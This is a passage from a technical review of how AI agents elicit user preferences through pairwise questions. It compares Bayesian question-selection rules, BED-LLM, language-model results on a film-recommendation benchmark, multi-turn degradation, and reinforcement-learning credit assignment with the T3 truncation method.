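The ellipsoidal method keeps much of the geometry but replaces the polyhedron with a normal distribution, which can tolerate an occasional error. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* describes another error-tolerant design, which outperformed existing questionnaires in most comparisons, in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people.

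### Valuing a question by the recommendation

Information about the weights is useful only if it leads to a better recommendation. The expected value of information measures this directly. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, define it as the average expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now:

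EVOI(question) = Σ P(answer) × max EU(option, given the answer) − max EU(option, now)

This can reverse the ranking of questions. Suppose there are two unseen films, D with scores of (0.2, 0, 0.8) and E with scores of (0.4, 0.6, 0). The four possible users value them as follows:

| Possible weights | Utility of D | Utility of E |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.34 | 0.66 |
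| (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| (0.6, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.44 | 0.78 |

Without asking anything, the agent would recommend E, with an expected utility of 0.64. "A over B?" has the higher information gain, but the agent should still recommend E whichever answer the user gives, so the question has no value. "B over C?" gives less information but identifies the one possible user who would prefer D. Recommending D to that user adds 0.12 to the utility, and there is a ¼ chance of meeting that user, so the question is worth 0.03. Information gain can therefore favor a question that wouldn't change the recommendation, which Vendrov and colleagues see as its main weakness.

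An agent that looks only one question ahead may also skip a question that is useful only in combination with later ones. Martin and colleagues address this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of questions and answers. Information gain is less prone to this problem because an answer counts as progress even if it doesn't yet change the recommendation.

#### When the options are hidden

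To calculate the value of information, the agent must know which options it could recommend, because it has to find the one with the highest expected utility for each possible answer to each question. In the original film task, the agent receives the 40 unseen films only after its last question. If it had them earlier, the calculation would be easy, since 190 pairs, two answers and 40 films require 15,200 utility calculations per turn.

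The agent could use the 20 seen films as stand-ins for the unseen ones, but Badola and colleagues generate the two sets differently, so a question that helps to choose among the seen films may be less useful for the others. The agent could also invent plausible lists of films and average over them, but that requires a good idea of how the unseen films are distributed and multiplies the computation.

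A third possibility comes from Martin and colleagues, who train a neural network on past sessions to predict, from the questions and answers so far, how much the user will like the eventual recommendation. The agent can then estimate a question's value without a list of the options. This would suit the film task because a program can generate any number of practice episodes, but it would work only if the new films resembled those in the episodes.

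Even a visible list can be too long to search for the best pair, since a million items form about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues therefore let the attribute scores vary continuously, use gradient-based optimization to find the most valuable pair of hypothetical items, and replace each with the nearest real one. They also describe a shortcut from Viappiani and Boutilier. The agent starts with any pair, works out which item it would recommend after each answer, and asks the user to compare those two items instead. If the user never makes mistakes, the new question is at least as valuable as the old one. This means good questions tend to compare the leading candidates, which the film task rules out.

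Vayanos and colleagues also choose questions to improve the recommendation, but they plan for the worst case. Their motivating example is a public agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The agency knows the alternatives in advance, and its answers show how it weighs fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation. They look for questions that guarantee a good recommendation even if the answers are as unhelpful as possible. The best questions changed when the aim was to minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case utility, so the best questions depend on how one intends to judge the recommendation.

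### Four Bayesian agents on the film task

Li and colleagues compared four agents on the 1,000 test episodes of the film task. Three used the variational belief and differed only in how they chose questions. The fourth chose questions by information gain and used the near-exact particle belief.

| Question rule | Belief | Best film found | Mean normalized rank | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
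| Random | Variational | 37.3% | 0.090 | 2.2% |
| Information gain | Variational | 41.0% | 0.071 | 6.4% |
| Uncertainty sampling | Variational | 42.8% | 0.062 | 1.4% |
| Information gain | Particles | 56.2% | 0.035 | 2.4% |

A random pick would be the best film 2.5% of the time, so all four agents learned a good deal about the user. Even with random questions, the recommended film ranked between fourth and fifth out of 40 on average. Random questions are less wasteful here than in the simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, probably because the region of possible weights is still large after ten answers.

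Better inference helped more than a better question rule. Switching from random questions to information gain added 3.7 percentage points, while switching from the variational belief to particles added 15.2. On the 3,600 episodes that Li and colleagues generated for training, the gains were 4.9 and 11.2 points. Information gain and uncertainty sampling did not clearly differ. Uncertainty sampling found the best film in 191 test episodes where information gain did not, and the reverse happened in 173, a difference well within the range of chance.

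The two improvements are not fully separate, because an agent with a better belief also calculates information gain more accurately. On the training episodes, the particle agent asked the most informative question available, as judged by the particle belief, 84% of the time, compared with 14% for the variational agent using the same rule. The variational agent's questions were still nearly as good, falling short of the best by 0.08 bits on average, compared with 0.29 bits for random questions. Reducing the shortfall by 0.21 bits per question added only about five points on those episodes, so removing the last 0.08 is unlikely to explain an increase of eleven. Most of the improvement probably came from drawing better conclusions from the answers. Li and colleagues did not test particles with random questions, which would have separated the two effects.

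The result holds for agents that calculate their own beliefs but not for language models trained to imitate those agents. The rule for choosing questions mattered more for the language models.

#### Why an agent repeats itself

The variational agent using information gain wasted 6.4% of its turns, or roughly two turns in every three episodes, asking about pairs it had already covered. It did so because the softened likelihood, the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 0.1, makes checking an answer for mistakes seem worthwhile.

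In the four-candidate example, a yes to "A over B?" leaves about 8% of the probability on the two candidates who prefer B under the softened likelihood. If the agent considers asking again, it expects another yes with a probability of 0.91 and calculates an information gain of 0.28 bits, although the true gain is zero. The agent would ask "B over C?" next, because its calculated gain is higher, at 0.63 bits. But as the new questions become less informative, the repeated question can have the highest calculated gain. This is consistent with the experiment, where 84% of the repeats fell in the last four questions.

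The agent using uncertainty sampling mostly avoided the problem. When the user answers yes to "A over B?", A's utility under the average weights rises, so the pair no longer looks evenly matched and the agent asks about a different pair.

Li and colleagues could have prevented exact repeats by excluding pairs the agent had already asked about, as they did in the other two puzzles. The error would remain, though, because the softened likelihood also assigns a positive gain to new pairs whose answers already follow from earlier ones.

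#### Why even near-exact inference falls short

The particle agent missed the best film in 43.8% of episodes. Its mean normalized rank of 0.035 corresponds to a position between second and third, so the misses were usually small. Some were unavoidable with only ten answers.

Other misses may come from the agent's assumptions. The near-exact agent calculates its belief almost exactly, but it uses the softened likelihood, which is the wrong model for a user who never errs. It therefore treats a close comparison as weak evidence, even though this user's answer is completely reliable. Like the variational agent, it also ignores ties, although it received No Preference on 3.1% of its questions, about five times the rate for random pairs.

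None of the four agents took the candidate films into account when choosing its questions. Li and colleagues did not test a rule based on the value of information, although their version of the task would have allowed it.

### Estimating information gain with a language model

All these rules need a list of possible users and a formula for how each would answer. Outside a puzzle, an agent may have neither, because people describe their tastes in words and a question can be about anything. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply both. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that expected information gain comes from.

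In their film test, each hypothesis about the user is a paragraph describing someone's tastes. On every turn, the system goes through these steps:

1. The language model writes a varied batch of profiles that might fit the conversation so far.
2. The system discards any profile under which the model gives one of the user's actual answers a probability below 0.2. It treats the remaining profiles, ideally five or more, as equally likely.
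3. The model proposes eight multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above".
4. For each question and each profile, the system reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the five answer letters.
5. It calculates the information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest value.

The last step uses the second formula from the start of this section. The system averages the answer probabilities over the profiles to get a predicted distribution over answers, then subtracts the average entropy of the individual profiles' answer probabilities from the entropy of that distribution.

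Choudhury and colleagues stress that the subtraction is essential. Earlier methods of this kind mostly assumed that a profile determines the answer, so they scored questions only by the entropy of the prediction. Such a method might ask about a user's favourite ice cream, because the answer is hard to predict, even though it reveals nothing about films. Subtracting the second term reduces that question's value to zero. Both terms use the same probabilities, so the subtraction requires no extra estimates.

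BED-LLM was tested on 200 simulated users. One language model wrote each user's profile from real ratings in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and another played the user. BED-LLM asked each user five questions and recommended ten films after each answer, and the model playing the user rated the films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model simply prompted to ask good questions. The advantage was clearest when the model asking the questions and the model answering them came from different families. Choosing questions by entropy alone gave no improvement over simple prompting.

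This is weaker evidence than the results on the film puzzle, because there is no true ordering of films to check against and the ratings come from the same model that plays the user. The film test also had a target of only five profiles, while in one guessing game the system's ranking of five possible questions had settled by the time it had ten hypotheses.

The guessing game was 20 Questions, which has right answers and therefore allows a clearer comparison. Across six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and three categories of things to guess, the average success rates were:

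| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| Questions chosen by entropy alone | 58% |
| Language model picks from the proposed questions | 39% |
| Simple prompting | 30% |
| BED-LLM without discarding inconsistent hypotheses | 27% |

Leaving out the check against earlier answers caused the largest loss. Without it, the models kept proposing hypotheses that those answers had ruled out. In one example, GPT-4o mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male. The quality of the belief mattered more than the exact rule for choosing questions, as in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but here the rule also made a substantial difference.

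The extra calculation makes each turn slower. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play 100 games of 20 Questions, compared with 26 minutes for simple prompting. If every game had lasted 20 questions, that would be 4.5 seconds per question compared with 0.8, but the true figure for BED-LLM is higher because its successful games end early. In the film test, scoring eight questions against five profiles requires computing 40 sets of answer probabilities per turn, as well as writing the profiles and checking them against every earlier answer.

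## How language models do without special training

In the film task, a language model has to ask questions, update its beliefs and make a recommendation by its own reasoning, whereas the Bayesian agents use formulas. It can fail at any of these steps separately. For example, it can ask good questions but misread the answers, or estimate the weights well but make an arithmetic mistake on the last turn. The benchmark scores only the final choice, so identifying the weak skill requires other experiments.

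### Scores on the film task

Badola and colleagues tested three leading models of the time and published the scores as a chart. Li and colleagues read these values from it:

| Model | Score | Average position of its pick among 40 films |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 15.7 |
| Random pick | 50 | 20.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two-thirds of the way from a random pick to a perfect score, and GPT-4o about a quarter of the way. Some of GPT-4o's gain over a random pick could come from simply favouring films with large total scores. All three models asked almost as many questions as they were allowed, so stopping early doesn't explain the results.

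These results date from 2025 and cover models released in 2024 and early 2025. Later models may do much better, but no scores for them on this task seem to have been published. In November 2026, Li and colleagues still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strongest language model with a reported result.

The Bayesian agent that asked random questions scored 91.0, so the answers to ten random questions contain enough information for a better recommendation than Gemini 2.5 Pro usually made. Unless Gemini's questions were worse than random ones, it lost most of its points when updating its estimate of the user's preferences or when using that estimate to choose a recommendation. The comparison slightly favours the Bayesian agent, which knew the range of the weights from the start. The published part of the benchmark's instructions doesn't give that range.

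### One model asks, another recommends

Badola and colleagues also split the film task between two models. One asked all the questions, and the other took over for the final turn and made the recommendation. The stronger model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the weaker was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model from the previous generation.

| Asks the questions | Makes the recommendation | Score |
|---|---|---|
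| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 67 |

The last score follows from Badola and colleagues' statement that having the stronger model take over improved on Flash's own result by 13%. The half-point difference between the two mixed teams is too small to mean anything.

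Badola and colleagues take the experiment as evidence of how much the last step matters. Using the stronger model for the final turn added about 9 points, whichever model had asked the questions. Using it for the ten questioning turns before that added nearly as much, 8 to 9 points, whichever model took the final turn.

The model that takes over for the last turn receives every question and answer, so it can estimate the weights afresh before it scores the films. The experiment therefore can't show whether Flash was worse at updating its estimates of the weights or at using them to score the films.

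The benefit of the stronger model's conversation is surprisingly large, given that replacing random questions with the most informative ones added only 1.9 points for the Bayesian agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs may have been easier for a language model to interpret, even if they carried little extra information. The second model may also have relied on the first one's comments. In the published sample dialogues, both the stronger and the weaker model write down conclusions as they go, and a model that relied on Flash's conclusions would repeat its mistakes. Passing on only the questions and answers would distinguish between these explanations, but Badola and colleagues don't report such a test.

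### Differences in questioning

Badola and colleagues compared in more detail the dialogues of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is even cheaper than Flash. They describe the differences and illustrate them with one simplified dialogue per model, but they don't count how often each difference occurs.

Flash-Lite usually investigated one attribute at a time. For example, it asked about a pair of films, one high in emotional intensity and one low, and then drew a conclusion about that attribute alone. Its questions were largely unrelated to one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro considered several attributes together and chose each question based on earlier answers. It generally picked films that were similar in most respects and differed mainly in the attributes it was comparing.

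Comparing attributes is better because the weights in this task are never negative. If two films differ only in their soundtrack scores, the user will prefer the one with the higher score, or have no preference if the weight is zero. With ten equally likely values for the weight, the answer provides 0.47 bits. If one film instead scores higher on soundtrack and the other scores higher on pace by the same amount, the answer shows which weight is larger, or that they are equal, and provides about 1.4 bits.

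Some of Flash-Lite's questions couldn't reveal the preference they were meant to test. For soundtrack presence, it compared two films that both scored high on that attribute, yet it still concluded that the user didn't care much for soundtracks. Its first question compared the first two films in the table. By the tenth, it had already reached its conclusion, and the last answer seems not to have affected the recommendation.

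Flash-Lite also ignored the other differences between the films. After one answer, it sorted all eight attributes into four the user liked and four the user liked less. After the second, it inferred that the user disliked dialogue, although the user had just chosen the film with much more dialogue.

The three-film example shows why sorting attributes into likes and dislikes goes wrong. The user prefers C, the film with the most visual detail, to B, so a model that sorts this way would record a liking for visual detail. The user also prefers A, the fast film, to C, so the model would then record a dislike of visual detail. The two answers are consistent, because visual detail, with a true weight of 0.5, matters less to this user than pace and more than dialogue.

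Gemini 2.5 Pro handled such cases better because, when an answer didn't fit, it reconsidered what it had inferred about pace and emotional intensity and asked a question to separate the remaining explanations. But it made the same error late in its sample dialogue, when it inferred that the user probably disliked heavy dialogue, partly because one film scored very high on it. In this task, such an answer could indicate at most a low weight.

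### Two small open models

Li and colleagues tested two freely downloadable models from Meta, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Both had to reply with only a question in a fixed format, so unlike the models in the benchmark, they could not reason in writing between turns. The results therefore underestimate what these models can do.

The 8-billion-parameter model never asked a valid question. Every attempt was malformed or lacked the required markers, so it used all ten turns without learning anything. It then named a film in the correct format. The film was the user's favourite in 3.2% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for a random pick. The model scored 50.4 on the benchmark's scale.

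Formatting was only part of the problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model a simpler answer format that was the same for every puzzle. The model then missed 0.36 bits of information per turn compared with the best available question, down from 0.80, which implies that many of its questions now received answers. But its recommendations did not improve. It found the best film in 2.2% of episodes, and its average normalized rank was 0.595. This is worse than a random pick, possibly because malformed recommendations count as last place.

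Part of the trouble arose when the model used the preferences it had inferred to choose a film. In 200 episodes, Li and colleagues shuffled the attribute scores among the titles of the 40 unseen films. A model that chooses by the scores should usually pick a different title after the shuffle, because its original pick now has different scores. The 8-billion-parameter model picked the same title in about 40% of episodes, so the titles themselves were evidently influencing its choice.

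Its results on a word-guessing puzzle from the same benchmark separate asking from updating more clearly, because the model's guesses were informative enough but it couldn't work out what the feedback implied. The model has to find a secret word in a list of 40, and after each guess it learns which letters are right. In 80% of games, the feedback on its first three guesses ruled out every word but one. Yet in 300 of the 400 games, it failed to name the word within 40 attempts.

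Li and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model on the 3,600 film episodes they had generated for training, restricting its output to valid questions and recommendations. The model found the best film in 7.8% of episodes, with an average normalized rank of 0.409, equivalent to a benchmark score of about 59. On the same episodes, the Bayesian agent that asked random questions found the best film 38.5% of the time.

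The larger model's questions were well formed but uninformative. On average, they fell short of the best available question by 0.39 bits, while random questions asked by the Bayesian agent fell short by 0.29 bits. Part of that difference may be because an agent that has learned less has better questions left to ask. The larger model also opened with the same pair of films in 38% of episodes. Each table of films accounts for only about 0.6% of episodes, so the model must have used that opening for dozens of different tables. The best first question depends on the scores in the table, which the model seems to have largely ignored.

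### Why models lose track over many turns

Similar failures occur in tasks that don't involve preferences. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took problems that models could solve from a single message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The user first asks the question, then adds in separate messages that the boy makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to abandon that answer later.

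Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. Most of the loss came from lower reliability. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same problem more than doubled. Two models trained to reason at length, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

Laban and colleagues identify four likely causes. The models propose complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions. They then rely too heavily on those answers, even when the answers are wrong. They give more weight to the first and last turns than to those in between. They also write long replies, which introduce further assumptions that the models can later confuse with what the user said.

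A follow-up experiment tested whether reminders help. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the user gave the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Original problem in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

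In both the second and last rows, the final message contains the whole problem. The last row differs only in having an earlier conversation before that message, but its score is 14 points lower. The model's own earlier replies probably cause much of that drop.

The film task prevents one of these errors, because the model can't recommend anything until it has asked its questions. It can still commit too early in its comments, as Flash-Lite did after a single answer. Neglecting the middle turns would also make its recommendations worse, because the fifth answer can matter as much as the tenth. Badola and colleagues didn't test whether a model recommends better films when it receives all ten questions and answers in one message. That test would directly measure the effect of spreading them over several turns.

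#### Whether newer models still have the problem

More recent models still lose accuracy when a task changes during the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches between related tasks. Each conversation ends with a request that has a known correct answer. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems and from 80% to 71% on database queries. Some losses were small, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 86% to 84% on software tasks. This is a harder test of memory than the film task, where the user's weights never change and a model only has to add new information to what it already has.

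Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to miscommunication between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They reduced the decline by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Their explanation fits vague requests better than it fits the film puzzle, where the answers are clear and the difficulty is in combining them.

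Other results suggest that the weakness is not inherent in language models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used a self-training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message accuracy.

### Asking questions that confirm a guess

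Flash-Lite introduced its second question by saying "I will confirm my understanding with another question." This may reflect a wider habit of seeking confirmation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. In each round, the model states its current guess, proposes a new sequence and is told whether the sequence fits the hidden rule. The test counts as confirming if the sequence fits the model's guess and disconfirming if it doesn't.

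All eleven models tested proposed more confirming than disconfirming sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about two disconfirming tests for every three confirming ones and found the rule in 73% of games. GPT-4o made one for every four confirming ones and found it in 11%. Models that made a larger share of disconfirming tests generally found the rule more often, but other factors also mattered. Switching on extended reasoning raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 33% to 41%, even though it then made a smaller share of disconfirming tests.

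Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on techniques that help people. In the first, they told the model to build a sequence that was the opposite of its last one in some respect. In the second, they asked it to find two rules at once, one for the sequences that fit and one for those that don't. With extended reasoning, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Without extended reasoning, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

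In a pairwise question, the equivalent of a confirming test is a pair whose answer the agent can already predict. If Flash-Lite has inferred that the user likes realism and then asks them to choose between a very realistic film and an unrealistic one, the answer will probably match its prediction. Such questions have low expected information gain, so an agent that calculates it correctly avoids them. In the number game, a player who makes only confirming tests may never discover that the guess is too narrow, whereas in the film task a confirming question mainly wastes a turn.

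### Learning from one recommendation to the next

A deployed recommender would serve the same user many times and could get better at questioning that user. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with real Amazon products and customers played by GPT-4o from written descriptions. The agent asks as many questions as it chooses, recommends a product and receives a comment from the customer. It then repeats the process with the same customer and a different type of product, keeping the earlier conversations in its context.

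In the current version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better than choosing products at random or by popularity. GPT-5.4's recommendations improved as it asked more questions within a conversation, but none of the three improved over ten successive conversations with the same customer. All three did clearly worse than Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that could read the customer's description. The products' true scores also come from language models, so the benchmark measures how well an agent can learn about a simulated customer. Yang and colleagues don't present it as a test of how well an agent would serve real customers.

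This may be because the earlier conversations contained nothing useful. To check, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each conversation, picked one run with questions about the customer's deeper preferences, and used it as the history for the next. With these histories, the model made better recommendations and asked fewer questions as the ten conversations progressed. Its early questions were about product features, such as whether a lamp should be solar-powered. Later ones checked its general picture of the customer as someone who cared about natural materials and sustainability. The model could therefore use information about deeper preferences once it had it, but didn't reliably ask for it.

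Instructions and clearer feedback didn't solve the problem, at least for GPT-4o. Telling the model exactly how far its recommendation fell short of the best product made no significant difference, nor did letting it carry forward its own summaries of past conversations. Yang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to keep a probability distribution over the customer's preferences, estimate how each possible answer would change it, and ask the question with the highest expected value. This is roughly what the Bayesian agents do, but the instructions produced no reliable improvement either.

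## Reinforcement learning and the problem of drifting beliefs

Language models do this task poorly without training on it, and an obvious remedy is reinforcement learning on many dialogues with simulated users. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on their preference-estimation task. The model receives a reward only at the end, based on whether its final estimate passes the 0.88 similarity threshold.

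The training program therefore has to spread one reward over as many as ten questions and ten revisions of the estimate, a problem known as credit assignment. Zou and colleagues argue that the usual methods handle this badly when a model's belief drifts from the truth partway through, because the poor later steps lower the credit for good early questions.

### How a final reward reaches the first question

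One of the training methods they used is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each step what reward the dialogue will finally earn. The credit for a step, called its advantage, adds up the changes in that estimate from then on:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

Here V is the critic's estimate and r is the reward, which is zero until the last step. The settings γ and λ range from 0 to 1, and lower values reduce the influence of later steps. Zou and colleagues set both to 1, so everything that happens after a question counts in full towards that question's credit.

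A made-up dialogue shows the problem:

| Point in the dialogue | Critic's estimate of the final reward |
|---|---|
| Before the first question | 0.40 |
| After two informative questions | 0.60 |
| After several turns of bad updating | 0.15 |
| End of the dialogue | Actual reward: 0 |

The two good questions raised the estimate by 0.20, the later turns lowered it by 0.45, and the failure at the end removed the last 0.15. The first question's advantage is the sum of these changes, −0.40, so training makes that question less likely even though it helped.

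Two other methods, GRPO and GSPO, have no critic. In GRPO, the model holds several dialogues with the same simulated user (five in this study), and the program compares each reward with the group's average. Every word in a dialogue gets the same credit, so a good question in a failed dialogue is penalized as much as the mistake that caused the failure. GSPO assigns credit the same way but limits the size of training updates for each whole reply rather than for each word.

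### Why progress might stop

The theoretical argument starts with a measure of how far the agent is from the truth. If b(w\*) is the probability that the agent's belief gives to the true weights, the distance is

Ψ(b) = −log b(w\*)

This is 0 when the agent is certain of the true weights, 0.7 when it gives them a probability of 50%, and 4.6 when it gives them a probability of 1%. An agent that considers all 100 million weight vectors in the film task equally likely starts at 18.4.

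The next step compares the model's way of revising its belief with exact Bayesian updating. The update error, c(b), is how much further from the truth the model ends up than a Bayesian reasoner would after starting from the same belief and hearing the same answer. It is an average over the questions the model might ask and the answers it might receive. The central assumption is that this error grows with distance:

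c(b) ≥ mΨ(b) − c₀ whenever Ψ(b) ≥ U₀

The positive constant m sets how fast the error grows. Intuitively, the less accurate a model's estimate of the user's preferences is, the more it will misinterpret a new answer.

Even under perfect updating, the average benefit of one more answer has an upper limit. The error has no such limit, because it keeps growing with Ψ. Beyond some distance the error must outweigh the benefit, and from there the agent makes no further progress on average. Zou and colleagues call this the belief trap region. They prove that progress stops once Ψ reaches

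U = max{U₀, (Ψ₁ + B + c₀)/m}, with B = 2(1/η − L log η)

Ψ₁ is how far an ideal reasoner starts from the truth. L measures how strongly the agent's choice of question depends on its belief. Every possible answer must have a probability of at least η, whatever the user's weights.

A second part of the theorem shows that the model can reach the trap quickly, because the gap between it and the ideal reasoner grows by a factor of at least 1 + m per turn on average. This part needs stronger assumptions: the error must grow in this way at every distance, and even the ideal reasoner must still be far from the truth when the model enters the trap.

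The minimum probability η is a poor fit for the film task. A user who always answers consistently has no chance of giving the opposite answer, so η is zero and B is infinite. If the user makes occasional random errors, the theorem applies, but only when the model's beliefs are extremely far from the true weights. In the three-film example, a Bradley–Terry user with a temperature of 0.1 says no to "A over B?" just under 1% of the time, which makes B more than 200. If m is below 1, the theorem guarantees a trap only when the model gives the true weights a probability smaller than e⁻²⁰⁰. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a trap could begin much earlier. The theorem is therefore better read as describing a mechanism than as predicting when a dialogue will go wrong.

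The proof also shows only that progress stops on average. A lucky answer could bring the belief back below the threshold, but Zou and colleagues define the trap as a region the agent doesn't leave.

### Can a useless tail reverse the credit?

The second theorem connects the trap to credit assignment under two additional assumptions. The first is that the critic's estimate increases with the probability the agent gives to the true weights, with a slope of at least κ. The second is that once the agent is in the trap, this probability falls by at least ρ per turn on average.

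Suppose the agent asks a question Δ turns before it enters the trap, and the dialogue then continues for L turns inside it. (This L is a number of turns, unrelated to the constant above.) With γ and λ at 1, the question's expected advantage is at most Δ − κρL. It is therefore negative if

κρ > Δ/L

Zou and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently long tail turns the credit for useful early questions into blame.

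However, this condition can never hold under the theorem's assumptions. It requires the critic's estimate to fall by at least κρL over the tail, which is more than 1 because Δ is at least 1. But the proof assumes the estimate lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by more than 1. The bound is correct, but it is too loose to show that the credit changes sign, because the proof allows every useful turn to raise the estimate by a full point.

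A simpler argument does show it for a single dialogue. When γ and λ are both 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, so a question's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the question. In a failed dialogue, every question for which that estimate was above zero therefore gets negative credit, however good the question was.

Over many dialogues, an accurate critic would largely correct for this. If a model usually goes wrong later in the dialogue, the critic's estimate before the question would already be low. A good question would then receive too little credit, but not systematic blame. The second theorem rules this out by assuming that the critic's estimate follows the agent's current belief and ignores the later decline. Its conclusion depends on this assumption, which is most plausible early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

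Zou and colleagues also looked for the effect in real training data. They took failed dialogues from a model trained with PPO and averaged the advantages over the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words). These early advantages drifted downwards. They were lower still when the maximum dialogue length rose from 6 to 15 turns, and higher when the program cut dialogues short.

Low advantages in failed dialogues are weak evidence by themselves, because with γ and λ at 1 they would occur whether or not the model's belief had drifted. The effect of longer dialogues fits the theory better, but it could also arise if the critic's estimates were higher for dialogues with more turns.

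### How they checked the growth assumption

Both theorems assume that update errors grow with distance. To test this assumption, Zou and colleagues replaced Ψ with the squared distance between the stated and true weights, and Bayes' rule with the linear-Gaussian formula described earlier. The test therefore doesn't compare the models with true Bayesian updating.

They collected more than 150,000 updates by Qwen2.5 models and grouped them by distance from the true weights. The assumption sets a lower limit on the error, so they fitted a straight line to the 10th percentile of the error in each group. The slope was positive for both models they plotted, at 0.097 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.466 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

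These lines cover only large distances, and Zou and colleagues chose the starting points after looking at the data. The smaller model's line starts at a squared distance of 10. The squared distance between two sets of eight weights between 0 and 1 is at most 8, so unless this test used more than eight attributes, the model must have given weights outside the permitted range. The larger model's line starts at 2, while the average for two random sets of eight weights is 1.33. The check therefore mostly covers estimates that are already worse than random ones.

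The slope also has a simpler explanation. The substitute formula makes bigger corrections when an estimate is further off, so a model that ignored every answer would fall further behind the formula at greater distances and produce a rising line too. The data support the claim that models fail to recover from very bad estimates, but they don't show that an ordinary error tends to grow into a large one.

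### T3: ending the dialogue early

T3 (Truncating Belief-Trapped Trajectories) is easier to defend as a remedy than the theory behind it. On every turn of a training dialogue, the program compares the model's stated weights with the true weights, and it ends the dialogue if their cosine similarity falls two turns in a row. This prevents the model from learning from turns where its estimates have probably drifted, and keeps those turns from affecting the credit for earlier questions. The program has the true weights because it created the simulated user, and the agent doesn't need them once trained.

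Two consecutive falls are common. With ten reference films, the rule would have cut off 51% of dialogues for the 7-billion-parameter model, 23% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 38% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

The scores below are the percentages of 300 test dialogues in which the final estimate passed the 0.88 threshold:

| Agent | Without T3 | With T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.67 | |
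| o3-mini | 44.67 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.67 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO | 42.00 | 49.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO | 51.67 | 52.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GSPO | 59.00 | 62.00 |

The choice of training method made more difference than T3 did. Plain GSPO beat PPO with T3 by 10 points. With 300 dialogues, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the gains for GRPO and GSPO could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain for PPO is suggestive but not conclusive. Other results also favour T3, including larger gains on the film-recommendation version of the task and a reduction of up to 34% in the text generated during training.

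#### Other stopping rules

Zou and colleagues tried several alternatives with PPO. One was to wait for a longer run of falling similarity. Another was to stop at random, with a fixed chance on each turn.

A third kind of rule averages how far the stated weights have moved over the last few turns and ends the dialogue when that average drops below a threshold, so it doesn't need the true weights. Zou and colleagues set the threshold so that a chosen percentage of the averages from earlier dialogues fell below it. In an adaptive version, the program recalculated the threshold every six training steps from new dialogues that weren't ended early.

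| Stopping rule during PPO training | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.00 |
| Similarity to the true weights keeps falling | 2 turns | 49.00 |
| | 4 turns | 44.33 |
| | 7 turns | 42.00 |
| Random | 20% chance per turn | 43.33 |
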